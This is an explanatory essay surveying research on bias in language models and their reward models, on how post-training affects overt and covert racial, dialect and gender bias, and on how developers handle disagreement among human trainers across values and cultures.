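The results on race were much less clear. Each model had to choose two names from a list of five typically White and five typically Black names, then link one to something good and the other to something bad. Choosing and linking names at random would give the stereotyped result about 28% of the time. Always choosing one name from each group, then linking them at random, would give it half the time. The six models gave it between 27% and 46% of the time, which is weak evidence of racial prejudice.

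Post-training as a whole also seems to leave much of what a model learned earlier intact. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues tested more than 780 saved versions of open models on StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs (*Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, 2026). The smallest OLMo 2 model acquired most of its bias in the first 7% of pre-training, while it was learning basic language skills. Supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning with automatic checks then changed the overall scores very little.

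Post-training shifted the models' preference for stereotypes slightly, in both directions. It strengthened the preference for stereotypes about professions by 14% in OLMo 2 and 10% in Qwen2.5, and weakened it by 9% in Llama 3.2. The preference for racial stereotypes fell slightly in all three. The researchers also copied internal activity from each pre-trained model into its post-trained version. This restored the stereotyped preference about as well as the post-trained model's own activity did, which suggests that both versions represent the bias similarly.

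Yahia and colleagues conclude that effective debiasing has to happen during pre-training, but their results don't quite support this, because none of the post-training they studied targeted these stereotypes. Changing the pre-training text isn't a simple fix either. Leaving out Reddit brought gender scores closer to neutral on both tests, but moved race scores in opposite directions on the two tests. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) cites an earlier finding of partial progress in post-training, where instruction tuning reduced some gender disparities in OLMo's output but preserved its occupational stereotypes.

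### When "black" is read as a color

*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama 3 70B before and after Meta's post-training and found that covert bias rose while overt bias fell. In the overt test, the researchers asked the model whether "black" was related to guilt, weapons or unpleasant things. The share of biased answers fell from 49.6% to 8.1%. In the covert test, the model had to pair "black" and "white" with words such as "revolver" and "wallet". It paired "black" with the negative word 64.1% of the time before post-training and 91.4% afterward, where 50% would be neutral.

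Sun and colleagues suggest that the post-trained model treats "black" and "white" in the word test as colors, so its safeguards against racial prejudice stay inactive. Two variations of the test support this explanation. When the prompt said that the words were colors, the result was almost unchanged, at 93.6%. When the researchers replaced the words with names such as DeShawn and Jake, the model gave the Black names the negative word only 38.5% of the time.

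They also took the internal activity of the smaller Llama 3 8B for "black" and "white" during the word test and inserted it into a question asking whether a hidden word referred to race or color. Activity from the post-trained model shifted the answer toward color, by almost exactly as much as when the original prompt had said the words were colors. Activity from the pre-trained model did not strongly favor either reading.

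If the model's failure to recognize race causes the bias, making it recognize race should help. Sun and colleagues tested this by steering, which means changing a model's internal activity while it runs. They recorded the post-trained model's activity for the phrase "Race: black and white" and inserted it during the word test. The share of biased pairings fell from 97.3% to 71.2% on average, and from 90.0% to 57.5% for weapons. Steering worked best in the early layers, the first stages of the model's computation. Most pairings remained biased, so either confusing race with color is only part of the cause, or steering only partly corrected that confusion.

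Fine-tuning worked better. The researchers wrote 431 ambiguous questions about "black" and "white", with answers that treated the words as referring to race. Training the early layers on these examples reduced biased pairings to about 42%, slightly past neutral, and cut biased answers in the overt test from 61.1% to 11.5%. Training all the layers reduced overt bias further, to 0.5%, but the model then failed to give a clear answer 16.8% of the time.

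The rise to 91.4% may not show racial prejudice. English uses "black" in many negative expressions that don't refer to people, such as "a black mood", and a model that treats the test as a question about colors might reproduce them. Sun and colleagues count an association as biased whenever someone could plausibly interpret it as racial. That standard is reasonable for text that people will read, but the result with names suggests that the figure would be a poor estimate of how the model treats a Black job applicant. Matched-guise probing avoids this problem because its prompts don't contain the word "black".

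The experiment shows that a safeguard works only if something in the prompt triggers it. Trainers mostly label answers in which the sensitive subject is obvious, so a model may learn to be careful only when the subject is obvious.

### Bias in reward models

Reward models can be biased too. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, tested 27 reward models and similar systems on pairs of sentences from StereoSet. One of them was Skywork-8B, a predecessor of the reward models that Liu and colleagues trained. The table converts the paper's log-odds to percentages.

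| Type of stereotype | Number of pairs | Pairs in which Skywork-8B preferred the anti-stereotype |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 242 | 36% |
| Profession | 827 | 42% |
| Race | 976 | 57% |
| Religion | 78 | 60% |
| All | 2,123 | 49% |

Skywork-8B favored stereotypes about gender and profession and disfavored those about race, although its overall figure looks neutral. The religion result is uncertain because it rests on too few pairs. Using this reward model could reinforce one kind of prejudice while reducing another. Of 16 models built specifically to give rewards, 12 significantly favored gender stereotypes and none favored the opposite.

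Different tests of gender bias also gave different results. The reward model ArmoRM-8B was almost perfectly balanced on Winogender's pronoun pairs but scored the stereotype higher in 67% of StereoSet's gender pairs. A reward model can stereotype and still look balanced on Winogender, because favoring "she" for nurses and "he" for engineers can cancel out. Small changes in the prompt also affected results. Skywork-8B scored the male wording higher in 73% of Winogender pairs, but in only 61% when the prompt explicitly asked for a completion.

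A reward model that avoids stereotypes can also favor irrelevant text. InternLM2-7B, which avoided stereotypes most strongly among the five models that Ghazaryan and Dönmez studied closely, preferred an irrelevant sentence to a relevant but stereotyped one 56% of the time. A language model trained on such rewards might learn to give irrelevant responses. However, the preference reversed when the prompt asked for a continuation, and the researchers didn't train a language model with any of these rewards to test the effect.

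Reward models also handle African American English less well. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research in which they were about 4% less accurate on texts in the dialect and tended to favor standard English. This is hard to trace to particular trainers because developers publish little about them. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) notes this lack of information when explaining why preference datasets may not be representative.

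If trainers favor one group, DPO will teach the model to do the same. *BA-DPO* (2026) describes experiments in which each answer was signed with a name from one of several groups. The starting model used each group equally often, so any later imbalance had to come from the preference data. DPO reproduced the bias in every setting. An adjusted version of DPO removed most of it, but developers must specify which attribute to correct for. The paper reports no public preference dataset that both identifies its trainers and marks answers by race or gender. Without one, researchers can't measure how much prejudice real trainers add in this way.

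### Do the tests predict decisions?

A word association doesn't harm anyone by itself, so the tests matter mainly if they predict how models treat people. Hofmann and colleagues found some evidence that the tests do. When asked to match the writers of tweets to occupations, the models associated Standard American English with jobs such as professor and economist, and African American English with jobs such as cook and guard. Jobs more strongly associated with African American English tended to have less prestige.

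The researchers also set up imaginary trials in which the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant. The models convicted 68.7% of speakers of African American English and 62.1% of speakers of Standard American English. In murder cases, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of African American English speakers and 22.8% of Standard American English speakers. No court would decide a case on a tweet alone, and a model with real evidence might rely less on dialect. Only some of the models had received human feedback, and Hofmann and colleagues didn't use these trials to compare GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, so the results don't show whether feedback made the decisions fairer.

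Hiring usually involves comparing applicants, which may increase a model's dialect bias. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026), three post-trained models rated dialect and standard versions of tweets on 12 traits, such as intelligence and politeness. When the models saw each tweet alone, they generally rated the standard version more favorably, but many of the gaps were small. The gaps widened when the models saw both versions together, by 52% on average for DeepSeek-V3. An employer who tests a model on one application at a time could therefore underestimate its bias when it ranks a shortlist.

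Kondapally and colleagues also told the models which dialect each tweet was in. The label reduced the bias of two models when tweets were seen alone, but it made two of the models more biased in side-by-side comparisons. In Sun and colleagues' study, by contrast, the names activated the safeguards. Naming the dialect isn't the same as naming a race, but Kondapally and colleagues' result makes it unsafe to assume that a model will behave well once it has recognized a sensitive subject.

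Bias in newer models is inconsistent from one task to the next. In *Redirected, Not Removed*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, about 45,000 prompts covering nine kinds of bias. In some, the model had to make a decision, such as whether someone from a high or low caste should lead a temple committee. In others, it had to fill in a blank or continue a sentence.

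Kumar and colleagues conclude that models resist stereotypes when a question is obviously about bias and reproduce them when it isn't, but their results only partly support this. When Claude Haiku 4.5 had to judge which of two scenarios was more plausible, it chose the stereotyped one only 16% of the time. GPT-5.4-mini did the opposite. It declined 23% of the prompts asking for a decision, and every decision it made followed the stereotype. When it completed sentences, it declined only 2% and followed the stereotype 57% of the time. Testing only its sentence completions would have badly underestimated the bias in its decisions.

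The decision prompts were also artificial, because they forced a choice between two groups and gave no other information. The best response was therefore to decline. An employer would normally supply each applicant's experience and qualifications. Kumar and colleagues also work for Enkrypt AI, an AI security company, which gives them a commercial interest in finding problems.

Kumar and colleagues found that models declined to fill in a blank with a caste 8.7% of the time when the description was negative, such as "polluted", but only 1.0% of the time when it was positive, such as "pure". For race, the rates were 13.6% and 3.4%. When the models did answer, they nearly always picked the stereotyped group. Calling only Brahmins pure implies that other castes are less pure, but no single answer contains an insult for a trainer to mark down. The difference in refusal rates could be a side effect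 of teaching models to avoid offensive text, but the researchers couldn't check this because they had no versions of the models from before post-training.

All of these models were smaller or older than today's strongest models. There is little reason to expect size alone to solve the problem, since both Hofmann and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues found that larger models had less overt bias but more covert bias. In Llama 3.1 405B, Zhao and colleagues measured an average of 3% for overt stereotypes and 72% for covert ones. But the before-and-after experiments only tested models with up to 70 billion parameters, so the effect of feedback on today's largest models is unknown.

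### Training aimed at bias

The results are somewhat better when developers train on examples chosen to reduce bias. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) reports that DPO on data about stereotypes steadily lowered Llama 3 8B's preference for stereotypes toward the neutral score of 50. Training for too long pushed the score below 50 and reversed the bias. Models also start with more bias against some groups than others, so the amount of training that corrects one stereotype may overcorrect another.

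Kondapally and colleagues addressed dialect more directly by training Llama 3.1 8B to give each tweet in African American English the same ratings it had given the standard version. When the model then rated tweets one at a time, the gap between dialects narrowed for six of the 12 traits. When it compared tweets side by side, the gap narrowed for four and widened for eight. The model had been trained on rating single tweets, and the improvement didn't carry over to ranking. An employer who wants fair rankings should probably include rankings in the training data.

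These experiments and the 431 examples that Sun and colleagues wrote suggest that post-training can change covert bias if the data target it. The experiments' mixed results also show that a model can improve on one test and get worse on another. Developers need to measure each kind of bias separately, on the task they want the model to do, and check that its answers remain useful.

### Would experts do better?

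Barnhart and colleagues trained on crowdworkers' preferences, as did Zhao and colleagues. Sun, Yahia and their colleagues studied post-training as a whole, which mixes many kinds of data. None compared experts' corrections with crowdworkers', so their results neither support nor rule out a benefit from expertise.

An expert who reads one answer at a time is probably no better than a crowdworker at noticing that dialect lowered a rating. Experts could contribute more by designing paired examples. A sociolinguist could write realistic applications in both dialects, and an employment lawyer could specify which differences between applicants may affect a decision. Crowdworkers or even a program could then check whether the ratings match.

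Trained professionals can also be prejudiced. Kondapally and colleagues cite research showing that clinicians unfamiliar with African American English often mistake its features for a speech disorder. If a company hired such clinicians to correct a medical model, their feedback could teach it to make the same mistake, which would then carry a professional's authority.

Any test of whether experts reduce bias more than crowdworkers do should include applicants who differ in qualifications as well as dialect. Otherwise a model that gave everyone the same rating would look perfectly fair, even though its ratings wouldn't help an employer choose between applicants.

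## Whose judgment counts when trainers disagree?

Someone has to decide which differences between job applicants should matter, and trainers will disagree. They also disagree about medical advice, politics and tone, sometimes for different kinds of reasons. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that her antidepressant is dulling her feelings and that she wants to stop taking it.

- One trainer approves a reply that says she can safely stop at once. That is an error, because stopping suddenly can cause withdrawal symptoms, and a psychiatrist can correct it.
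- Two psychiatrists who both know this may still disagree. One wants the reply to help her plan a gradual reduction, and the other wants it to urge her to stay on the drug. They give different weight to her wishes and to the risk of relapse, so more medical knowledge won't settle the matter.
- At the end she says thank you, and trainers have to choose between "You're welcome!" and "Glad I could help!" Most have no real preference, but the form requires an answer.

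Developers should correct the error, keep a record of the dispute over values, and ignore the choice between pleasantries, but a preference pair looks the same in all three cases. Simple mistakes seem to account for a minority of disagreements. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, Santosh T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) cites an analysis of two public preference datasets in which trainers disagreed on more than 30% of examples. The analysis attributed fewer than a quarter of those disagreements to pure error.

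### How far do experts agree?

The clinicians who judged ChatGPT's replies about mental health for OpenAI reached the same verdict 71–77% of the time. That sounds high, but people who approve most replies will often agree by luck. If two clinicians each approve 80% of replies at random, both will approve 64% of the time and both will reject 4% of the time, so they will agree on 68%. A common correction, Cohen's kappa, is:

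(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the share of replies that clinicians approved, so the table tries three possibilities.

| Share of replies each clinician approves | Agreement by chance | Kappa if they agree on 71% | Kappa if they agree on 77% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| 70% | 58% | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| 80% | 68% | 0.09 | 0.28 |

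The same raw agreement rate can therefore mean moderate agreement or very little. InstructGPT's crowdworkers agreed about 73% of the time, close to the clinicians' rate. But they were comparing answers to ordinary requests, so the similar rates don't show that clinical training made no difference.

*What Users Cannot See* gives better evidence that expertise narrows disagreement. Its lay raters barely agreed about emotional support, while its clinically trained raters had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.80 on whether a reply soothed the user and 0.69 on whether it reframed the problem.

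Harder cases can divide experts much more. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 answers from four models on eight five-point scales, after a 90-minute session to align their standards. Only about 27% of the variation in the ratings came from real differences between the answers. The psychiatrists disagreed more about answers on suicide than about those on attention deficit disorder, although mistakes about suicide are more dangerous.

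Interviews helped explain the pattern. Psychiatrist A asked first whether an answer could hurt someone, B asked whether it would encourage the person to seek help, and C looked for cultural context and plain statements of the chatbot's limits. On the scale for boundaries and disclaimers, C gave 92% of answers a 2 because they didn't remind the user that the advice came from an AI and not a professional. Psychiatrist A thought that suggesting professional help was enough. C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 answers that A gave a 4.

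Three psychiatrists are too few to show how common each view is in their profession. The answers also scored fairly well on average, and a narrow range of quality tends to lower this kind of statistic. But C rated boundaries by a definite standard that few answers met, so those ratings clearly weren't careless.

Averaging makes ratings more repeatable, but it doesn't resolve such a dispute. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), a study of simulated counseling, a single expert's ratings had a reliability of only 0.20 to 0.26 on four of five scales. Panel averages had a reliability of 0.79 to 0.84. Another panel would probably produce similar averages, but averaging A's 4 and C's 2 gives a 3, which neither psychiatrist thought was right.

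### Trainers' identities and beliefs

Some disagreements follow from who the trainers are and what they believe. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, asked 641 Americans to rate 15 social media posts, then measured their attitudes with standard questionnaires. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to rate anti-Black posts as racist (a correlation of −0.57), and so were more conservative people (−0.44). Both groups were also more likely to find harmless posts in African American English offensive.

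Race itself mattered less. Black participants rated the anti-Black posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness, and white participants rated them 3.59. The two groups didn't differ significantly on whether the posts were racist. So a company that recruits trainers of different races could still end up with people who share the same beliefs.

Large differences like these don't appear in every task. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), which studied posts about American elections, found that raters' demographics generally had small effects. The strongest was the effect of political ideology on whether people labeled a post as speculation, at 0.27 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association).

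Most datasets can't reveal such patterns because only a few people rate each item. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, had 104 people judge the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations and recorded each person's age, gender and ethnicity. Some ethnic groups agreed among themselves more than others did, so a group's average can hide much disagreement within it. Aroyo and colleagues also found that a varied pool of raters disagreed much more, which makes it harder to define a correct label or a good rater.

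A varied pool of trainers may still be worthwhile on factual questions. González Barman, Lohse and de Regt argue in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?* that people in different social positions notice different mistakes and faulty assumptions. Their argument is philosophical and doesn't include an experiment.

### Which opinions do trained models express?

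*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compares nine models' answers to 1,498 multiple-choice questions from American opinion polls with the answers of 60 groups. The score is 1 for a perfect match and falls as the answers get further apart. If everyone in a group chooses the first of four options, a model that chooses the second scores 0.67 and one that chooses the last scores 0.

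The table compares OpenAI's pre-trained davinci with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF.

| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | −0.109 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | −0.069 |

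The later model, text-davinci-003, matched every one of these groups less well, but the decline was smallest for liberals and people with high incomes. One reason for the decline is that the model usually put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer, while members of any real group disagree. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%, higher than even Democrats gave him.

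Santurkar and colleagues noted that the groups OpenAI's models matched best resembled the InstructGPT trainers, who were mostly young and college-educated. They didn't conclude that the trainers caused the shift, because OpenAI hadn't disclosed who trained its commercial models. An AI21 Labs model that was also tuned with human feedback showed no such shift.

Later results make it less likely that trainers' liberal views are the whole explanation. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested seven open reward models on many of the same poll questions and found that their opinions best matched those of Southerners with less formal education. These models may have kept some opinions from pre-training, since the pre-trained models in the earlier study also tended to match people on lower incomes.

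The demonstrations may matter more than the comparisons. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the opinions of Llama 3 and Qwen3 models through post-training in *Value Drifts*. Supervised fine-tuning changed the models' opinions quickly, in a direction that depended on the data. One small Llama model became much more neutral on immigration after training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, but more supportive of it after training on another dataset. Preference training then changed little, because the chosen and rejected answers in common datasets usually took the same position. It did change the model's opinions when Bhatia and colleagues built pairs whose answers took clearly different positions.

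### How a majority vote erases a minority

Suppose all of a company's trainers judge the same 1,000 answers on some subject, and 60% accept every answer while the other 40% object to every one. If the company records only the majority verdict on each answer, its data will show 1,000 acceptances, just as if all the trainers had agreed.

Smaller panels preserve some objections, but only because of who happens to be chosen. A single trainer chosen at random objects 40% of the time. A majority of a random panel of five objects 32% of the time, a panel of 25 about 15%, and a panel of 101 about 2%. Hiring more trainers therefore makes the labels more consistent, but the labels then reflect the minority's objections less often.

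Keeping every trainer's vote helps, but reinforcement learning can still make the minority's preferred answer very rare. If 60% of trainers prefer answer A to answer B, the Bradley-Terry formula gives A a score about 0.405 higher, which is the logarithm of 0.6/0.4. Training that fully optimizes the usual objective multiplies the starting model's odds of writing A over B by exp(0.405/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from that model. If the starting model wrote A and B equally often and β is 0.1, the odds become about 58 to 1, and the trained model writes A 98% of the time. It would match the trainers' 60–40 split only if β were 1.

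*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* reports a similar effect. The researchers trained models on poll answers from two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, and varied each group's share from 0% to 100%. When one group supplied more of the data, the models sided with it more often than its share of the data. This happened with all five training sequences, on questions the training had covered. The effect mostly disappeared when the models reasoned before answering.

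Balanced data didn't always undo a preference a model had already learned. Further supervised fine-tuning on an even mixture restored balance, but DPO on the same mixture changed the models little. Bringing a strongly one-sided model back to the middle with DPO required data in which the other group had a clear majority.

### Weighting trainers by reliability

Majority voting also counts a careless trainer as much as a careful one. *REALM*, a method from Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), gives each trainer a reliability r between 0 and 1 and learns it while training the model. It treats a label as partly the model's own prediction and partly a random guess among K options:

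P(label) = r × (model's probability for that label) + (1 − r) / K

Suppose the model is 90% sure that a comment is a personal attack, and a trainer says it isn't. With two options, the formula gives that label a probability of 14% if the trainer has r = 0.9 and 46% if the trainer has r = 0.1. The unreliable trainer would often give that label anyway, so it changes the model very little. If a trainer keeps contradicting what the model has learned from everyone else, that trainer's r falls.

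REALM beat the best alternative by an average of 2.9 percentage points on three real datasets whose raters varied widely in quality. However, Ghiasvand and colleagues tested it only on small models that chose from fixed labels. They also built each pool of raters from the best and worst available, which favors a method that distinguishes good raters from bad ones.

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) apply a related idea to preference pairs in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*. They object that ordinary DPO treats a 3–2 vote the same as a 5–0 vote. Their method has four steps.

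1. A program makes a provisional estimate of which answer is better in each pair.
2. It compares each trainer's votes with those estimates to work out how reliable the trainer is.
3. It estimates the better answers again, giving reliable trainers more influence, and repeats steps 2 and 3 until the results settle.
4. During DPO, pairs on which reliable trainers agree count for more.

The agreement score in step 4 is 1 for a unanimous vote but only 0.03 for a 3–2 vote among equally reliable trainers. Another formula turns the score into a training weight that can't fall below one half. At a middling setting, the 3–2 pair has a weight of 0.53 and the 5–0 pair 0.98, so a badly contested pair still has considerable influence.

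Both methods can mistake a minority view for error because they assume there is one correct answer behind the votes. Suppose the same three trainers outvote the same two on every political question. The program will probably treat the majority's answers as correct and mark the other two trainers as unreliable. If it gives the three a reliability of 0.9 and the two a reliability of 0.3, the majority's share of the influence rises from 60% to 82%, and the agreement score rises from 0.03 to 0.32. Training then treats the question as more settled, even though nobody has changed their mind.

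Aroyo and colleagues removed raters who gave every conversation the same label. This is a sensible way to exclude people who click without reading, but it would also exclude someone with a strict standard that no answer met. Psychiatrist C, who gave almost every answer the same low score on boundaries, could easily be removed by a rule like this, and it took an interview to establish that C was applying such a standard.

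Ghiasvand and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They aim to recover a correct reference label, and distinguish their work from methods that preserve disagreement. Their extended version estimates a trainer's reliability separately for each task, so her unpopular political views needn't reduce the influence of her medical knowledge. It would still treat those views as guesses on the political task. Developers would do better to measure reliability on questions with known answers and use it only for questions of that kind.

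### Keeping the disagreement

Developers can instead keep the whole distribution of ratings. Several trainers judge each answer, and a reward model learns to predict how their judgments split, such as 60% acceptable and 40% unacceptable. Developers can then set rules for contested answers. They might reject any answer that at least a quarter of trainers consider dangerous, or train the AI to explain both sides of a political dispute.

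Someone still has to choose that rule. Xu and colleagues compare the approach to a court that issues one binding judgment but also publishes the dissenting opinions. Others can then inspect the choice, which they can't do when the data contain only the winning judgment. The method costs more because each answer needs several trainers, and developers can't apply it to old data in which only one person judged each answer.

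Modeling individual trainers or groups separately preserves information about whether the same people object each time, which a distribution of votes doesn't show. Each vote is labeled with the trainer or group that cast it, and the model learns to predict how each would judge a new answer. Developers then choose a panel of trainers or groups and combine their predicted votes. Ghiasvand and colleagues describe two earlier systems of this kind. One predicted each rater's label separately and did better than a model trained on the majority vote. The other, called jury learning, lets developers choose the panel.

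Choosing the panel gives developers a great deal of power, because a different panel can reach a different verdict. A trainer's demographic group is also only a rough guide to their opinions. The results on racist beliefs suggest that a panel balanced by race could still be one-sided, but balancing it by belief would require developers to collect sensitive information about their trainers.

Telling a model whose views to reflect doesn't solve the problem. Santurkar and colleagues asked models to answer as members of particular groups. Most models matched those groups somewhat better, but they still represented some groups better than others. Elle found no evidence that similar prompts could steer reward models away from their biases.

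### What if trainers have no preference?

All these methods assume that a rating reflects a trainer's actual preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers should check this before deciding how to combine ratings. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions they have no opinion on, and that small changes in wording can change their answers.

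Ghafouri and colleagues looked for people who had rated the same or very similar material more than once. One person rated a chatbot's standard greeting in reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Another read two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, which differed only in wording, and gave them harm ratings of 100 and 0.

The researchers sorted 44 cases in which someone's ratings of identical material differed by at least 15 points. They judged that 57% involved no real preference and 32% a preference that the person had made up on the spot. Another 9% looked like confusion about the task, and only one case seemed to reflect a genuine but unsettled view. These percentages describe only inconsistent ratings, so they don't apply to human feedback in general. When people rated the harm of differently worded but equivalent requests, 71% of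 their ratings were within 15 points of each other.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that raters' inconsistency leans in one direction rather than being random, so it does not average out over many ratings, contrary to what defenders of current practice say. On a dataset of harmful requests, less consistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower, and removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of requests.

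That is a good reason to measure consistency, but a weaker reason to remove people. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the filter may favor strict raters partly because of how the scale works. It could discard the sincere views of more permissive raters, as reliability weighting can. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge they don't know whether filtering would produce better reward models. A simpler and safer step would be to let trainers answer "no preference" and to repeat a few questions, so that developers can see which subjects produce unstable answers.

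### Employers' instructions

Trainers may not be free to record their own view, even when it is firm and well-founded, because the employer's written instructions usually define a good answer. Raters of DeepMind's Sparrow chatbot judged whether it had broken the company's rules, even if they disagreed with those rules. OpenAI, not its clinicians, wrote the guides that defined a good reply in sensitive conversations.

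Knowledge of the rules can also be mistaken for expertise. In the DICES project, the experts were company staff who write the guidelines for raters and oversee safety evaluations. They disagreed with the majority of ordinary raters on 34% of conversations. In 30% of all conversations, the expert said unsafe and the majority said safe, and in 4% the reverse happened. Aroyo and colleagues didn't establish how much of this gap came from the experts' better judgment and how much from their familiarity with company policy.

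Instructions matter most on political subjects, where professional expertise can't settle the answer. Business Insider reported in February 2025 that xAI instructed trainers to watch for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture" in Grok's answers. Its training documents also listed subjects, including racism and antisemitism, that Grok should avoid unless a user raised them. Some workers thought the approach favored right-wing views. Trainers who disagreed could follow the guidance or risk a poor evaluation, so a more diverse workforce wouldn't necessarily have produced more diverse data.

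Companies have legitimate reasons to give trainers instructions. Without them, a model's answer to a question might depend on which trainers had judged similar ones, and nobody could be held responsible for the result. But outsiders can criticize a rule only if they can read it. OpenAI publishes its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, and in August 2025 it reported on a survey of more than 1,000 people around the world. Participants ranked possible answers to the same prompts and explained their choices, and OpenAI compared their rankings with rankings based on the Model Spec. It found broad agreement and revised some passages where participants disagreed with the document, though it did not adopt every change they wanted.

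In a 2023 experiment by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, about 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on rules for a chatbot. Anthropic then trained a model on the resulting rules. The model showed less social bias on the BBQ test than one trained on the company's own rules, and was about as capable. The public wrote the rules, but Anthropic still decided how to select the participants, combine their proposals and turn them into training data.

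## Can trainers judge what is appropriate in another culture?

The Americans who wrote rules for Anthropic's chatbot were not qualified to judge what people in Cairo find rude. *NormAd* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024) presents a test built from 2,633 short scenes about etiquette in 75 countries. In one scene, Michael finishes everything on his plate at a friend's dinner party to show how much he enjoyed the meal. Many British and American hosts would be pleased, but the dataset lists this as unacceptable in Egypt because a guest should leave a little food to show that the host provided plenty. Guests in Cairo would mildly offend their hosts if they followed a chatbot's advice to clear their plates.

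A trainer who grades the advice "clear your plate" for a visitor to Cairo has to know the Egyptian custom about leftovers, judge whether the advice respects it, and decide whether the model should follow it. These tasks may call for different people. An Egyptian is likely to know the custom, and anyone who has read about it can see that the advice breaks it. Whether the model should follow a custom is a policy question, and it is much harder to answer for customs about women's jobs than for customs about leftovers.

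### Knowing a custom and using it

Outsiders can apply an unfamiliar custom well if someone writes it down. Rao and colleagues gave two Indian graduate students 480 scenes from eight cultural regions, each with the relevant rule, and the students' judgments were 95.6% accurate. Students from India, China and South Korea also judged 36 scenes from their own countries, knowing only the country and a general value such as respect for the host, and were right about 92% of the time. This second test was tiny. GPT-4 had also written the scenes to fit the rules, so most cases were probably clearer than a real conversation. Still, for ordinary etiquette, a company could have local people write the rules and trainers elsewhere apply them.

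Models often fail to apply customs they can identify. Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Within*, wrote 9,261 scenarios using the Cultural Atlas, the same Australian guide to customs that *NormAd* used. In one, a guest in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped present, which the host should set aside to open later. When the prompt named only the country, three models picked the customary behavior from two options 76–87% of the time, but recommended it in only 58–75% of their free-form answers. Multiple-choice tests therefore overstate how well a model will advise someone, so trainers need to read whole answers.

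The models also failed to apply customs they had learned when the prompt contradicted them. When it falsely claimed, for example, that Indonesians open gifts immediately, the share of good written answers fell to 16–43%. In two of the models, the researchers could stop the false claim from influencing the answer, and those models then gave the right advice in 86–89% of the cases where they had learned the custom.

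Fine-tuning on good answers about each country made the models even more likely to accept false claims. Llama 3.1 8B resisted 17% of false claims before this training and 6% afterward. Adding examples of answers correcting false claims raised the rate to at least 85% for all three models, even for countries left out of the training. But the models also became somewhat less likely to accept true claims, so such a model might contradict a user who accurately describes her own community.

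### How much do ratings vary with culture?

Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, searched more than a thousand candidate datasets and found only eight that recorded where safety raters came from as well as their age and gender. They then grouped the raters' countries using the Inglehart-Welzel map, which uses the World Values Survey to place countries on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from an emphasis on survival to one on self-expression.

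In six of the eight datasets, raters' cultural region helped predict their ratings even after the researchers accounted for age, gender and, where available, ethnicity. But adding region reduced the unexplained differences between individual raters by only about 4.6% on average, and by less than 7% in all but one dataset. A company can therefore use trainers' countries to predict something about how groups will differ, but very little about how a particular trainer will judge an answer.

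Small average differences can still matter for particular texts. To find these, Saakyan and colleagues divided the map into four quadrants and looked for items that only one quadrant would consider unsafe. For each quadrant, they estimated the probability H that most people there would object, starting from the assumption that every rate of objection was equally likely. An item's score for quadrant A is:

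H for A × (1 − H) for each of the other quadrants

An item counts as culturally sensitive if the score is above 0.5 for exactly one quadrant. The table shows how this works for two quadrants. The first row uses the real ratings of a social media post expressing disgust at the Roman Catholic Church, and the other rows are invented.

| Objections in A | Objections in B | H for A | H for B | Score for A |
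|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 0 of 8 | 0.98 | 0.002 | 0.98 |
| 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.64 |
| 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.47 |

All five raters from traditional, self-expressive countries called the post harmful, and none of the eight from secular, self-expressive countries did. By this method, 11–14% of items were culturally sensitive in the four largest datasets suitable for the comparison, and the reported overall figure is roughly 10%. When each group has only three raters, one person's vote can decide whether an item counts, as the invented rows show. The problem is real, but its measured size depends heavily on the threshold. With a stricter threshold of 0.7, the overall share drops to about 3%.

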